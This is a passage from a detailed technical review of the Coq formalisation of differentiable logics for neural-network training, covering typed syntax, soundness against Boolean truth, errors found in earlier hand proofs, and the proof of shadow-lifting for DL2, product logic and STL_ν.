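The claim holds even without differentiability. A slope of 1 means that once t is close enough to ρ, both "ρ and t" and "t and ρ" differ from t by less than a third of the gap between ρ and t. How close t must be can vary with ρ. But there are uncountably many values of ρ, so for some n, being within 1/n is close enough for uncountably many of them, and two of these, say ρ and σ, lie less than 1/n apart. The value of "ρ and σ" must then be within a third of the gap from both σ and ρ, which is impossible.

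## The 2024 encoding in Coq and its 2026 revision

Work on the Coq code began before the hand proofs were published. Dagstuhl Publishing (2024), which archives the code, dates the code to 21 April 2023, about six weeks before Ślusarz and colleagues presented LDL at a conference. Affeldt and colleagues published a much smaller language than LDL in 2024 and rebuilt parts of it for the 2026 paper.

### Expressions that carry their type

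The 2023 paper defines well-typed expressions in two steps. The grammar first allows nearly any combination of symbols, including lookups past the end of a vector, and the typing rules then keep only the combinations that make sense. Affeldt and colleagues merge these steps by defining an inductive type of expressions for each type in the language. Members of an inductive type can be built only from a fixed list of constructors, so every member of "expr Real" is an expression that denotes a real number.

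| Constructor | What it takes | Type of the result |
|---|---|---|
| ldl_real | a real number | Real |
| ldl_idx | a position from 0 to n − 1 | Index n |
| ldl_vec | n real numbers | Vector n |
| ldl_bool | true or false | Bool x |
| ldl_cmp | ≤ or =, and two Real expressions | Bool x |
| ldl_and, ldl_or | a list of Bool x expressions | Bool x |
| ldl_not | a Bool def expression | Bool def |
| ldl_fun | a function from ℝⁿ to ℝᵐ | Fun n m |
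| ldl_app | a Fun n m and a Vector n expression | Vector m |
| ldl_lookup | a Vector n and an Index n expression | Real |

The x after Bool is a flag with two possible values, def and undef, which controls negation.

The mistake in the 2023 robustness example shows how this works. Let f be a digit classifier, of type Fun 784 10, and x an image, of type Vector 784. By the row for ldl_app, the expression ldl_app f x has the type Vector 10. Now suppose that i is a pixel position, of type Index 784, and someone writes

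```
ldl_lookup (ldl_app f x) i
```

The constructor ldl_lookup requires its two inputs to have the same n. The first input fixes n at 10, so the second must have the type Index 10, and Coq rejects i. The faulty lookup is therefore not a valid expression, and no definition or proof has to handle it. A constant position can't be out of range either, because MathComp represents a position below n as a number together with a proof that it is smaller than n. When n is 784, for example, 784 can't be used as a position because there is no proof that 784 is smaller than 784.

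This style, called intrinsic typing, also guarantees most of what the 2023 type soundness theorem established. In Coq, the interpretation function's type requires it to map an expression of type t to a value of the kind that belongs to t. Coq checks every case of the function against this type before accepting the definition, so no separate induction is needed.

### Bool as a real number

The function type_translation assigns each type a kind of value. It sends Vector n to lists of n real numbers, Index n to positions below n, and Fun n m to functions from lists of length n to lists of length m. It sends both Real and Bool to the real numbers in every logic.

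This lets one function work for logics with different domains, but Coq doesn't check that each logic's values stay within its domain. Gödel logic should only use values from 0 to 1, yet Coq would accept a Gödel interpretation that returned 7, because 7 is a real number. Affeldt and colleagues therefore had to prove separately that the fuzzy interpretations stay between 0 and 1, a step the 2023 paper had skipped.

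Each logic has its own translation function, with one case per constructor. The most complex case is the STL_ν conjunction. Affeldt and colleagues separately define the two formulas in it that contain exponentials, to prove lemmas about each. They also define a Boolean interpretation, which assigns true or false to the same expressions and is used for comparison in the soundness theorems.

### A flag for negation and lists of conjuncts

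All the logics share one syntax, but DL2, unlike the others, has no operation for "not", so the flag marks whether a formula may contain negation. The constructor ldl_not accepts only a formula marked def and returns another formula marked def. Comparisons and constants can have either mark, while "and" and "or" require the same mark on every formula in their list. A formula marked undef therefore contains no negation at any depth, and DL2's theorems are about these formulas.

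Any logic can interpret a formula without negation, so the undef mark doesn't restrict a formula to DL2. In 2024, Affeldt and colleagues also used undef for a theorem about STL_ν that fails when negation is present.

STL_ν needs "and" and "or" to take lists, so Affeldt and colleagues had to extend the definitions of the other logics. For Łukasiewicz logic, the conjunction of a list of M values becomes

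max(sum of the values − M + 1, 0)

which for M = 2 is the familiar max(a + b − 1, 0). DL2's "or" needs more care, because the sign of a product of negative numbers depends on how many there are. The 2024 definition multiplies the product by (−1)^(M+1), which keeps the result at or below zero for lists of any length.

### What the core language leaves out

Affeldt and colleagues dropped lam, let and quantifiers from LDL. Lam and let are easy to do without because Coq has its own variables and definitions. In the 2024 robustness example, f, x and δ are Coq variables, and a Coq definition names the formula. The contexts used in 2023 are no longer necessary. Quantifiers are harder to replace. A theorem can use Coq's own "for every" to range over all images, but the result is a proposition, not a number that could serve as a training loss.

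The 2024 language has no implication either. According to the paper, this is because connectives over lists don't always allow classical implication, and any logic with associative "and" and "or" can define "a implies b" as "not a or b". But associativity doesn't seem to determine whether this definition is available. DL2 has associative connectives but can't use the definition, because the flag rules out negation. In STL_ν, whose connectives are not associative, the syntax still allows "not a or b" as a list of two formulas.

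DL2 loses more than the other logics because the Coq version keeps only ≤ and = of LDL's six comparisons. DL2 handles negations by pushing them inwards until they become comparisons, which needs < and ≠.

There is no arithmetic on real expressions either, so sums and distances must be written as functions on vectors. Functions in this language always return vectors, so in the robustness example the L∞ norm returns a vector of length 1, and the formula looks up its entry at position 0 before comparing it with δ. The formula requires only that the outputs for x and v differ by at most δ. It omits the premise that x is close to v, and the code declares ε but never uses it. The formula therefore isn't the full robustness property, though it agrees with how Fischer and colleagues train, since they treat the premise as a search region.

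### Versions with infinity

The syntax includes the constants "true" and "false" for every logic, so every translation function must return a value for them. The value of "true" should be at least as high as any other, and the value of "false" at least as low. The fuzzy logics have such values, but STL_ν has no highest or lowest real number to use, and DL2 has no lowest one.

Affeldt and colleagues wrote two versions of both logics. One uses the extended reals (the real numbers plus −∞ and +∞), with true and false as the top and bottom of the domain, as in 2023. The other uses only the real numbers, and its constants true and false have arbitrary values, 1 and −1 in STL_ν and 0 and −1 in DL2. One odd result of using finite values is that the DL2 formula 5 ≤ 3 has the value −2, which is lower than the value of false.

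Infinities cause worse problems for calculus. In the STL_ν conjunction of "true" and a formula with the value 1, the expression used when the minimum is positive contains the term ∞ · e^(−∞), which is infinity times zero. Derivatives also become awkward to handle. The proofs about derivatives, including those of shadow-lifting, therefore use the finite version, and the extended version covers only logical properties.

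The 2026 paper adds another use for infinity in STL_∞, where conjunction is the minimum. This logic needs a value u such that the minimum of x and u is always x, and only +∞ satisfies this. Affeldt and colleagues report that the extended reals made these proofs more laborious because the library has fewer lemmas about them. The tactics lra and nra, which prove inequalities automatically, also don't work on the extended reals, so they had to solve the inequalities one by one.

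### Four flags and finite functions

In the 2026 syntax, each logic except STL_ν now has two conjunctions, ∧ and ⊙, and two disjunctions, ∨ and ⊕. Implication is again a separate connective. Some of the old symbols have changed meaning. In DL2, ∧ was addition in 2024 but is the minimum in 2026, when addition is written ⊙, so the meaning of a DL2 theorem about "and" depends on the version.

One flag could no longer describe which connectives a logic has, so Bool now carries four. The paper defines three combinations:

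| | Negation | Implication | ⊙ and ⊕ | ∧ and ∨ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzy logics | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| DL2 | no | yes | yes | no |
| STL_ν | yes | no | no | yes |

The last entry for DL2 conflicts with the rest of the paper, which interprets DL2's ∧ and ∨ as minimum and maximum and proves theorems about them. The printed combination of flags would rule out any formula containing ∧ or ∨, but the theorems don't have to use that combination. For example, the lemma that DL2's ⊙ is associative requires the flag for ⊙ and ⊕ and leaves two other flags open. STL_∞ has all the connectives, and one of its lemmas uses the type for fuzzy logics.

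No flag covers the constants, so the syntax allows all of them, even though the 2026 paper gives no value for "false" in DL2 or for either constant in STL_ν.

The 2026 revision also adds functions of two arguments. In the 2024 grammar a function takes a single vector, but subtracting one output from another requires two. The new type Fun₂ l m n covers functions that take vectors of lengths l and m and return a vector of length n. Affeldt and colleagues considered it necessary for realistic properties. The robustness formula now also takes flags as arguments, so one definition can serve logics with different connectives.

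Replacing lists with finite functions shortened the code more than any other change. The 2024 encoding stored the parts of a three-formula conjunction in a list, while the 2026 revision uses a function that assigns a formula to each of the positions 0, 1 and 2. Both hold the same information, but the function simplifies proofs by induction, which assume a claim for the conjuncts in order to prove it for the conjunction. With a list, the assumption applies to the list's members, so a proof has to show that a formula is a member each time it uses the assumption. With a finite function, it only has to name the formula's position.

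Affeldt and colleagues had to write their own induction principle in both versions, but they report that the new one is much simpler. The change removed about 650 lines without fundamentally altering what the language can express.

### One line or a hundred

The work a proof takes depends heavily on the logic. For DL2, the 2024 proof that "and" is associative is one line long. It unfolds both sides into sums, removes the zeros that end each sum, and applies the library's lemma that addition of real numbers is associative.

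The same statement for Yager logic takes about 100 lines. On paper the idea is short. Write u, v and w for 1 minus each of the three values. Both groupings should then give

max(1 − (u^p + v^p + w^p)^(1/p), 0)

The inner conjunction takes a p-th root, and the outer one raises it to the power p. These steps cancel only when the base isn't negative, since a fractional exponent requires that. If the inner conjunction was cut off at 0, they don't cancel, and the proof has to show that the whole result is 0 under both groupings. Coq requires an argument for each of these steps, although the lra tactic can settle many of the inequalities.

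The code is organised by logic, and its size reflects these differences:

| File | Contents | Lines, 2024 | Lines, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| mathcomp_extra.v | lemmas on repeated sums, minima and maxima | 504 | 520 |
| analysis_extra.v | lemmas for analysis and extended reals | 820 | 745 |
| ldl.v, later dl.v | syntax, interpretations, definition of shadow-lifting | 417 | 681 |
| dl2.v | DL2 | 259 | 325 |
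| fuzzy.v | the four fuzzy logics | 731 | 1,590 |
| stl.v | STL_ν | 977 | 1,206 |
| dl2_ereal.v | DL2 with infinities | 211 | 207 |
| stl_ereal.v | STL_ν with infinities | 362 | 478 |
| stl_infty.v | STL_∞ | – | 234 |
| seq_calc.v | proof rules for three fuzzy logics | – | 2,354 |
| seq_calc_dl2.v | proof rules for DL2 | – | 532 |
| seq_calc_stli.v | proof rules for STL_∞ | – | 491 |
| Total as published | | 4,281 | 9,372 |

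The rows for 2026 add up to 9,363 lines, nine fewer than the published total. About two thirds of the growth comes from the three files on proof rules. The language itself takes up only 681 lines. STL_ν takes almost four times as many lines as DL2. *Formalisation of Differentiable Logics in Coq*, the guide that Ślusarz keeps with the code under the account name ndslusarz, explains how to download and build the code. Building it makes Coq recheck all the proofs.

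### Adding another logic

Slides from an August 2024 talk, hosted by the Topos Institute (2024), present the Coq version as an easy way to try out extensions. A user can add a logic that uses only the existing connectives by choosing the flags and writing a translation function, without changing the syntax. Eight of the 16 constructors in the 2026 syntax, including those for vectors, lookups and network application, have the same meaning in every logic. The other eight, for the connectives, comparisons and constants, need definitions specific to the new logic.

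The proofs are the larger task. Coq checks that the new function returns a real number for each formula, but not that that number lies within the intended domain or that "and" satisfies any law. The general definition of shadow-lifting and the library lemmas can be reused, but each property needs its own proof. A logic similar to an existing one takes less work to add, and the four fuzzy logics share a file because some of their proofs are the same. A new connective takes more work because it requires another constructor and another case in every existing translation function and in the induction principle.

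Affeldt and colleagues suggest replacing the real numbers with a general algebraic structure, so that they could prove common consequences once instead of separately for each logic. They are also looking into adding Capucci's logic. Its truth values run from 0 to infinity, so translating Bool to ordinary real numbers would not be enough.

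## Soundness against Boolean truth and the errors the formalisation exposed

The language formalised in Coq in 2024 has no quantifiers, so every formula in it is either true or false once its numbers and functions are fixed. Affeldt and colleagues could therefore compare each logic with two-valued truth. Ślusarz and colleagues had replaced that standard with provability in LJ in 2023 because their language included quantifiers.

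### The 2024 definition

Let ⟦e⟧_B be the Boolean interpretation of a formula e, which is True or False, and let ⟦e⟧_L be its value in a differentiable logic L. The logic is sound if, for every formula e and for both Boolean values b,

⟦e⟧_L = ⟦b⟧_L implies ⟦e⟧_B = b

In a fuzzy logic, soundness against Boolean truth requires that a formula with the value 1 is true and a formula with the value 0 is false. The 2026 paper calls this property adequacy and sets it aside in favour of soundness for proof rules.

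For formulas without quantifiers or free variables, the first requirement is equivalent to the 2023 notion of soundness. This is because LJ's arithmetic rule decides every comparison between numbers, and the other rules then prove every true combination of comparisons and refute every false one. A false formula with the value 1 is therefore a counterexample to soundness under both notions.

The 2023 proofs used the second demand only as a step, and it was not part of the definition. In a fuzzy logic it follows from the first, because if e has the value 0, "not e" has the value 1 and must be true. DL2 has no such negation, so the second demand needs its own proof there.

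Soundness does not constrain the values between full falsity and full truth. Gödel logic is sound, yet it gives "100 = 101" the value 0.995. A network can therefore bring a formula to within 0.005 of full truth and still violate it.

### Inversion lemmas for Gödel and product logic

The soundness proof is an induction like the one for Gödel logic in 2023, with truth in place of provability. The cases for "and" and "or" need inversion lemmas, which go from the value of the whole formula back to the values of its parts. For example, if a Gödel conjunction has the value 0, then one of its conjuncts has the value 0, because a minimum is one of the numbers it is taken from. By the induction hypothesis, that conjunct is false, so the whole conjunction is false.

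Four such lemmas are needed, and only two of them hold in all the fuzzy logics:

| If this holds | then this should follow | Gödel | Product | Łukasiewicz | Yager |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "and" has the value 1 | every conjunct has the value 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| "and" has the value 0 | some conjunct has the value 0 | yes | yes | no | no |
| "or" has the value 1 | some disjunct has the value 1 | yes | yes | no | no |
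| "or" has the value 0 | every disjunct has the value 0 | yes | yes | yes | yes |

In product logic, the second row holds because a product is zero only if one of its factors is. The third row holds because a + b − a · b equals 1 − (1 − a) · (1 − b). This is 1 only if 1 − a or 1 − b is zero, so a or b must be 1.

In Łukasiewicz logic, two conjuncts of 0.5 give max(0.5 + 0.5 − 1, 0) = 0, although neither is 0. Two disjuncts of 0.5 give min(0.5 + 0.5, 1) = 1, although neither is 1.

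### False formulas with the value 1

A failed lemma only shows that this particular proof doesn't work, while a false formula with the value 1 shows that the logic is unsound. For Łukasiewicz logic, "5 ≤ 3 or 5 ≤ 3" is one such formula, and another uses equality. The fuzzy comparison gives "1 = 2" the value

1 − |1 − 2| / (1 + 2) = 2/3

so "1 = 2 or 1 = 2" has the value min(2/3 + 2/3, 1) = 1, although it is false.

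Similar cases can arise in training. Suppose a specification requires a classifier to be confident about one of two classes, with "0.9 ≤ p or 0.9 ≤ q", and the network gives both classes a probability of 0.45. Each comparison has the value 1 − 0.45/1.35 = 2/3, and the disjunction again has the value 1. The network is far from meeting the requirement, but the loss is already at its best value. The loss is also flat there, so it provides no gradient for correcting the network.

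Leaving out "or" would not help as long as the language keeps negation. "Not (1 = 2)" is true and has the value 1/3, so its conjunction with itself is true but has the value max(1/3 + 1/3 − 1, 0) = 0. Negating that conjunction gives another false formula with the value 1.

Łukasiewicz logic does not have this fault for valid formulas, which are those with the value 1 under every assignment of values to their atomic parts. Some assignments use only 0 and 1, and there the connectives agree with the ordinary ones, so every valid formula is also valid in two-valued logic. A training loss, however, evaluates a formula at one particular set of values, most of which lie strictly between 0 and 1.

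Yager logic with p = 1 is Łukasiewicz logic, so the same counterexample applies. Other exponents need their own. With p = 2, two copies of "1 = 2" are not enough, because

((2/3)² + (2/3)²)^(1/2) ≈ 0.94

With three copies, the sum of squares is 4/3 and its square root is about 1.15, which the cap reduces to 1. So "1 = 2 or 1 = 2 or 1 = 2" is a counterexample. In the Coq language, this is a single disjunction over a list of three formulas.

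A disjunction of n copies of a formula with the value a reaches 1 when n is at least (1/a)^p. For "1 = 2" and p = 10, that takes 58 copies. Formulas with values closer to 1 need fewer copies, so two are enough for "100 = 101", which has the value 0.995, even at p = 10. Yager logic is therefore unsound for every finite p, though a larger p requires more disjuncts or disjuncts with values closer to 1. The problem disappears only in the limit as p goes to infinity, where Yager logic becomes Gödel logic.

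### How Yager logic came to be listed as sound

The versions of the 2023 paper differ on Yager logic. The text published in June 2023 describes every fuzzy logic except Łukasiewicz as sound relative to LJ, but its table lists all four as sound.

In one preprint version, Ślusarz and colleagues withdraw the claim for Yager logic as well, but the table still has "yes" for both and the appendix contains a full soundness proof for Yager logic. The table in another preprint version has "no" for both. They seem to have corrected the text, the table and the appendix at different times.

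Affeldt and colleagues, who include three of the 2023 authors, explain that they tried to prove the soundness of Yager logic by analogy with the other fuzzy logics, because many of the proofs were similar, and overlooked that it is not sound. They credit the Coq formalisation with revealing this mistake. They now call Yager logic unsound, whereas the preprint left the question open.

The appendix shows where the analogy fails. Apart from a case for implication, which only the product proof has, the proofs for product logic and Yager logic have the same cases in the same order, and the introduction to the Yager proof still cites the product lemma by its number. When a product conjunction has the value 0, the proof concludes that one of the factors is 0, which is correct. At the corresponding point for Yager logic, the proof starts from

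max(1 − ((1 − a)^p + (1 − b)^p)^(1/p), 0) = 0

and concludes first that the p-th root equals 1, and then that a or b is 0. Neither step is valid. The maximum is also 0 when the root is greater than 1. Even when the root is exactly 1, both values can be positive. With p = 2, for example, this happens when a and b are both about 0.29.

The step fails for formulas that the appendix covers. For example, "Not (5 ≤ 3)" is true and has the value 0.25. With p = 2, the root used to calculate the conjunction of two copies is about 1.06, so the conjunction has the value 0. By the appendix's lemma, LJ should then derive a contradiction from this conjunction, but LJ can prove both conjuncts. The negation of the conjunction is false but has the value 1, which contradicts the theorem itself.

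The Łukasiewicz proof in the same appendix makes the same inference from a conjunction with the value 0. A proof assistant would have rejected both proofs at this line, because the inference requires a proof that a or b is 0, and there is none.

### Comparisons outside the interval from 0 to 1

The second error that Affeldt and colleagues report concerns the comparisons that the 2023 paper added to the fuzzy logics. The values of these comparisons should lie between 0 and 1, and they depend on the relative difference, (r − s)/(r + s). Affeldt and colleagues say that nobody proved the scaling correct because it seemed obvious.

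It is right when both numbers are positive, because r + s is then always larger than the difference. With a negative number it can fail. The value of "3 = −1" is

1 − |(3 + 1) / (3 − 1)| = 1 − 2 = −1

The formula divides by zero when r = −s, so on paper "1 = −1" has no value. In MathComp, division by zero gives zero, so a literal translation into Coq would give this false equation the value 1.

Values outside [0, 1] also break the inversion lemmas. In product logic, where "and" is multiplication, a conjunction should have the value 1 only if every conjunct has the value 1. But "3 = −1 and 3 = −1" has the value (−1) · (−1) = 1, although both conjuncts are false. Product logic would therefore have been unsound with these comparisons. Proving the lemma in Coq requires showing that all values lie between 0 and 1, which exposed the error.

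The preprint by Ślusarz and colleagues is inconsistent about the formula for ≤. Its table for Gödel logic uses the hyperbolic tangent of the difference, while its appendix keeps the relative difference for the other three fuzzy logics. But its worked example uses the relative difference for Gödel logic too, giving 5 ≤ 3 the value 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. The hyperbolic tangent would give about 0.04.

The hyperbolic tangent keeps the values in range, but it levels off quickly. When r exceeds s by 10, its slope is below 10^(−8), so training would get almost no signal from a large violation.

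Affeldt and colleagues kept the relative difference and added two safeguards. If r = −s, the comparison gets 1 or 0 according to whether it is true. Otherwise, an outer maximum cuts off negative values:

⟦r = s⟧ = max(1 − |(r − s)/(r + s)|, 0)

⟦r ≤ s⟧ = max(1 − max((r − s)/(r + s), 0), 0)

These are the formulas printed in the 2024 paper. The first is correct for all real numbers, but the second still fails for some negative ones. For "−3 ≤ −5", which is false, r − s is 2 and r + s is −8. The fraction is −0.25, the inner maximum turns it into 0, and the comparison gets the value 1.

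The cause is the sign of the denominator. When r + s is negative, dividing by it reverses the sign of the difference, so true and false comparisons trade places. Dividing by |r + s| instead solves the problem. The following table compares the three versions:

| Comparison | True? | 2023 fraction | As printed in 2024 | With \|r + s\| |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 ≤ 5 | yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 ≤ 3 | no | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
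| 3 ≤ −1 | no | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 ≤ −1 | no | undefined | 0 | 0 |
| −3 ≤ −5 | no | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| −5 ≤ −3 | yes | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 |
| −3 ≤ 1 | yes | −1 | 0 | 1 |

In the last row, the printed formula gives a true comparison the value 0, which violates both requirements of the definition. Coq could not have accepted a soundness proof for this formula, because the language includes negative numbers and "−3 ≤ −5" is a counterexample. The formula in the checked code must therefore differ from the printed one, unless the theorem there has an extra condition that the paper omits.

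The version with |r + s| meets both requirements. Its value is 1 exactly when r ≤ s, and 0 only when r − s is at least |r + s|, in which case r is greater than s.

The difference matters for robustness, where one of the comparisons is −δ ≤ d for a change d in an output. For example, −0.2 ≤ 0.15 is true, but the 2023 formula gives it the value −6. The outer maximum in the printed 2024 formula raises this to 0, which hides the mistake without correcting it. Using |r + s| gives the correct value, 1.

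Even the repaired formula is a poor loss when r is positive and s is zero or negative. In that case r − s is at least |r + s|, so the value is always 0. "0.01 ≤ 0" and "100 ≤ 0" therefore both count as completely false, and reducing the 100 to 50 doesn't change the value. DL2 gives them the values −0.01 and −100, which reflect the size of each violation.

### Where truth begins in DL2 and STL_ν

In the fuzzy logics, the ends of the interval naturally represent true and false, and ordinary comparisons can evaluate to them. The domains of DL2 and STL_ν lack such ends, and Affeldt and colleagues found no agreement in the literature on how to state soundness for these logics. The paper that introduced the STL conjunction did not state it.

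Adding −∞ and +∞ as the values for false and true keeps the definition unchanged. For STL_ν, this gives the vacuous theorem already described, because comparisons always have finite values. For DL2, only the half of the definition for false is vacuous, because no comparison reaches −∞. The value for true is 0, which "3 ≤ 5" reaches.

A more useful choice is to treat non-negative real numbers as true and negative ones as false. This agrees with STL_ν's comparisons, since "r ≤ s" has the value s − r, which is at least 0 exactly when the comparison holds. The value of "r = s" is −|r − s|, which is 0 when the numbers are equal and negative otherwise.

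However, counting 0 as true conflicts with negation. In STL_ν, "3 = 3" has the value 0 and negation flips the sign, so "not (3 = 3)" also has the value 0, and both formulas count as true. If 0 counted as false instead, both would count as false.

One could also remove zero from the domain. "3 = 3" would then need a positive value, such as 1, while "3 = 3.001" would keep its value of −0.001. As the right-hand side approached 3, the value would rise smoothly towards 0 and then jump to 1. Affeldt and colleagues rejected this option because it complicates the comparisons and creates a point where the function has no derivative, which damages shadow-lifting.

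### The theorem for formulas without negation

They decided to keep zero and give up negation. Their theorem for STL_ν covers every formula e that contains no "not":

if ⟦e⟧ ≥ 0, then e is true

if ⟦e⟧ < 0, then e is false

The proof depends on the sign of Varnai and Dimarogonas's conjunction. When the smallest conjunct is negative, the formula for that case divides a sum of negative terms by a positive number, so the result is negative. When the smallest conjunct is at least 0, so is the result. The two inversion lemmas for "and" follow. If a conjunction is at least 0, then every conjunct is at least 0, and if it is negative, then some conjunct is negative.

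For example, the conjuncts of "3 = 3 and 5 ≤ 3" have the values 0 and −2. With ν = 1, the conjunction has a value of about −1.66, so it is false by the theorem. Replacing 5 ≤ 3 with 3 ≤ 5 changes the conjuncts' values to 0 and 2 and the conjunction's value to exactly 0, so it is true by the theorem.

"Or" flips the signs of the disjuncts, takes their conjunction and flips the sign of the result. A disjunction is therefore at least 0 exactly when its largest disjunct is, which gives the other two lemmas. The connectives take lists in Coq, so each lemma there is about a list of any length and the formula at a given position in it.

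This theorem is stronger than soundness for Gödel logic in one respect. It determines the truth of every formula without negation, not only those that reach an extreme value, because every real number is either at least 0 or below 0. Such a formula e is true exactly when its value is at least 0, since the second clause makes e false if its value is negative.

The same reading works for DL2. Its values are never positive, so "at least 0" means exactly 0. DL2's "and" adds these values, and the sum is 0 only if every term is. Its "or" multiplies them and corrects the sign, so the result is 0 if any factor is and negative otherwise. The theorem corresponds to what Fischer and colleagues had shown by hand for the original penalties, which are zero exactly when the formula holds. The theorem also gave the first soundness proof for any fragment of STL_ν.

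DL2 uses 0 for True and −1 for False, and STL_ν uses 1 and −1. These finite values fit this reading. Soundness would also hold with any other negative number for False and, in STL_ν, any non-negative number for True. The theorem also holds in the versions with infinities. Affeldt and colleagues note that STL_ν could omit both constants without affecting the main results.

Losing negation matters less for some formulas than for others. "Not (r ≤ s)" has the value r − s, which has the wrong sign only when r and s are equal, and a network's outputs will rarely make them exactly equal. But "not (r = s)" has the value |r − s|, which is never negative, so it would be true in STL_ν for all numbers. The usual fix is to replace a negated comparison with its opposite, but the 2024 language has neither < nor ≠.

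The restriction also affects implication, which the language can express only as "not P or S". Affeldt and colleagues write that their theorem already covers problems such as ε-δ-robustness. It covers the conclusion, that the output changes by at most δ, because this contains no negation. The premise, that x is close to x̂, has to stay outside the formula and define the region in which training searches for the worst input.

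They proved three versions of soundness for STL_ν, including the vacuous one, and describe trying out different statements in Coq as "extremely rewarding". They suggest an "approximate 0" as a possible next step for negation.

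## The machine-checked proof of shadow-lifting

A sound logic can still be a poor guide for training. Gödel logic is one example, because it interprets conjunction as the minimum. Varnai and Dimarogonas introduced shadow-lifting to exclude such conjunctions. It is a property of slopes, so proving it takes calculus, whereas the soundness proofs needed only algebra and induction.

### The slope at equal values

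Take n formulas that all have the value p. Change one of them to p + h, keep the others at p, and divide the resulting change in the conjunction by h. The limit of this quotient as h tends to 0 is the partial derivative of the conjunction with respect to that conjunct. Affeldt and colleagues call a logic shadow-lifting if

∂⟦p_1 ∧ … ∧ p_n⟧ / ∂⟦p_i⟧ > 0 where every conjunct has the value p

for every position i and every p other than 0. The derivative exists only if the quotient has the same limit for positive and negative h.

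Shadow-lifting matters for training because of the chain rule. The gradient with respect to a network weight is a sum with one term per conjunct, and each term is the product of two slopes. The first is how fast the conjunct changes with the weight, and the second is how fast the conjunction changes with the conjunct. If the second slope is zero, that conjunct adds nothing to the gradient, however badly the network violates it. Shadow-lifting guarantees that the second slope is positive when all the conjuncts have equal values, but it guarantees nothing about the first, which depends on the comparison and the network.

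Suppose each of a digit classifier's ten outputs moves by 0.1 more than δ allows. In STL_ν and DL2, each of the ten comparisons has the value −0.1. If training halves the violation for one output, the minimum of the ten values is still −0.1, but the DL2 conjunction rises from −1 to −0.95, and the STL_ν conjunction with ν = 1 rises from −0.1 to about −0.0975.

The value 0 must be an exception because STL_ν has a kink there. With ν = 1 and two conjuncts at 0, raising one has no effect, because the minimum stays at 0 and the formula gives 0 whenever the minimum is 0. Lowering one by a small amount lowers the conjunction by about 0.83 times that amount.

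### Conjunctions that fail

For the Gödel conjunction of two values, min(p, p + h) is p when h is positive and p + h when h is negative. The slope at h = 0 is 0 from above and 1 from below, so the partial derivative doesn't exist at any p.

The Łukasiewicz conjunction fails shadow-lifting in a different way. When two conjuncts equal p and one is raised by h, its value is max(2p + h − 1, 0). At p = 0.3 this is 0 for all small h, so the derivative exists but equals 0. At p = 0.8 the derivative is 1, which is acceptable, but shadow-lifting must hold at every nonzero p. With ten conjuncts, it fails for every p up to 0.9. Yager logic with exponent 2 has a smaller flat region. Two equal conjuncts give 0 up to about p = 0.29, and beyond that the derivative is about 0.71 until p reaches 1.

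Affeldt and colleagues attribute all three failures to the use of a minimum or maximum, which makes these logics not differentiable everywhere. That explains the Gödel case, but at p = 0.3 the Łukasiewicz conjunction is differentiable and fails because it is flat. A minimum in the definition also doesn't rule out shadow-lifting, because the STL_ν formula contains one and still satisfies the property. The negative results have less support than the positive ones, since Affeldt and colleagues state in 2026 that they disproved shadow-lifting only with pen and paper.

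### DL2 and product logic

The library MathComp-Analysis had derivatives but no theory of partial derivatives, so Affeldt and colleagues defined partial derivatives. For the i-th one, they add h times the vector with 1 at position i and 0 elsewhere to the point (p, …, p), and take the limit of the difference quotient as h goes to 0.

DL2 interprets "and" as a sum. Raising one term by h raises the sum by h, so the quotient is 1 for every h and the derivative is 1.

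For product logic, when all n conjuncts equal p and one changes to p + h, the conjunction changes from pⁿ to pⁿ⁻¹ · (p + h). The difference is pⁿ⁻¹ · h, so the derivative with respect to that conjunct is pⁿ⁻¹, which is positive whenever p is. In the 2026 notation, both results are about ⊙, while ∧ does not satisfy shadow-lifting.

A positive slope can still be far too small to train with. The table compares the slopes for different numbers of conjuncts, including the STL_ν result derived below:

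| Conjuncts | DL2 | STL_ν | Product, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.39 |
| 784 | 1 | 0.0013 | about 10⁻³⁶ |

With one conjunct per pixel, product logic is still shadow-lifting, but its gradient is useless unless one takes logarithms first.

### STL_ν with positive values

The STL_ν conjunction has separate formulas for a positive and a negative minimum. Each formula requires two limits, one with h above 0 and one with h below, because the sign of h determines which conjunct is the smallest. The proof therefore has to cover four limits. Varnai and Dimarogonas sketched a proof for the positive formula in 2020 but, according to Affeldt and colleagues, did not mention that there is another case.

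Let p be positive. If h is above 0, the n − 1 unchanged conjuncts are the smallest and have weight 1. The changed one lies h/p above the minimum in relative terms, so its weight is w = e^(−νh/p). The conjunction is

((n − 1) · p + w · (p + h)) / (n − 1 + w)

Subtracting p cancels everything in the numerator except w · h. Dividing by h then leaves

w / (n − 1 + w)

As h tends to 0, w tends to 1 and the quotient tends to 1/n.

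If h is below 0, the changed conjunct is the smallest and has weight 1. The others now have weight w = e^(νh/(p + h)). The same subtraction and division leave

1 / ((n − 1) · w + 1)

which also tends to 1/n. The two sides agree, so the partial derivative exists and equals one over the number of conjuncts.

If the conjunction is differentiable at that point, each of its n slopes must be 1/n, because idempotence makes them add up to 1 and commutativity makes them equal. The calculation is still necessary because a formula containing a minimum might not be differentiable there.

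### STL_ν with negative values

When the minimum is negative, the formula averages a_min · e^(ã_i) in place of each a_i, and this substitution makes the limits harder.

Let p be negative and h above 0. The unchanged conjuncts are the smallest, and the changed one has ã = h/p, which is negative. With w = e^(νh/p), the conjunction is

((n − 1) · p + w · p · e^(h/p)) / (n − 1 + w)

Subtracting p and dividing by h gives a product of two factors:

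w / (n − 1 + w) · (e^(h/p) − 1) / (h/p)

The first factor tends to 1/n, as before. The second has the form (e^t − 1)/t with t tending to 0. Its limit is the slope of the exponential function at 0, which is 1, so the product tends to 1/n.

For h below 0, the changed conjunct is the smallest, with the value p + h. Each of the others has ã = −h/(p + h), which we can call t, and the weight w = e^(νt). The conjunction is

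((n − 1) · w · (p + h) · e^t + p + h) / ((n − 1) · w + 1)

After subtracting p and dividing by h, the quotient splits into a sum:

1 / ((n − 1) · w + 1) + (n − 1) · w / ((n − 1) · w + 1) · ((p + h) · e^t − p) / h

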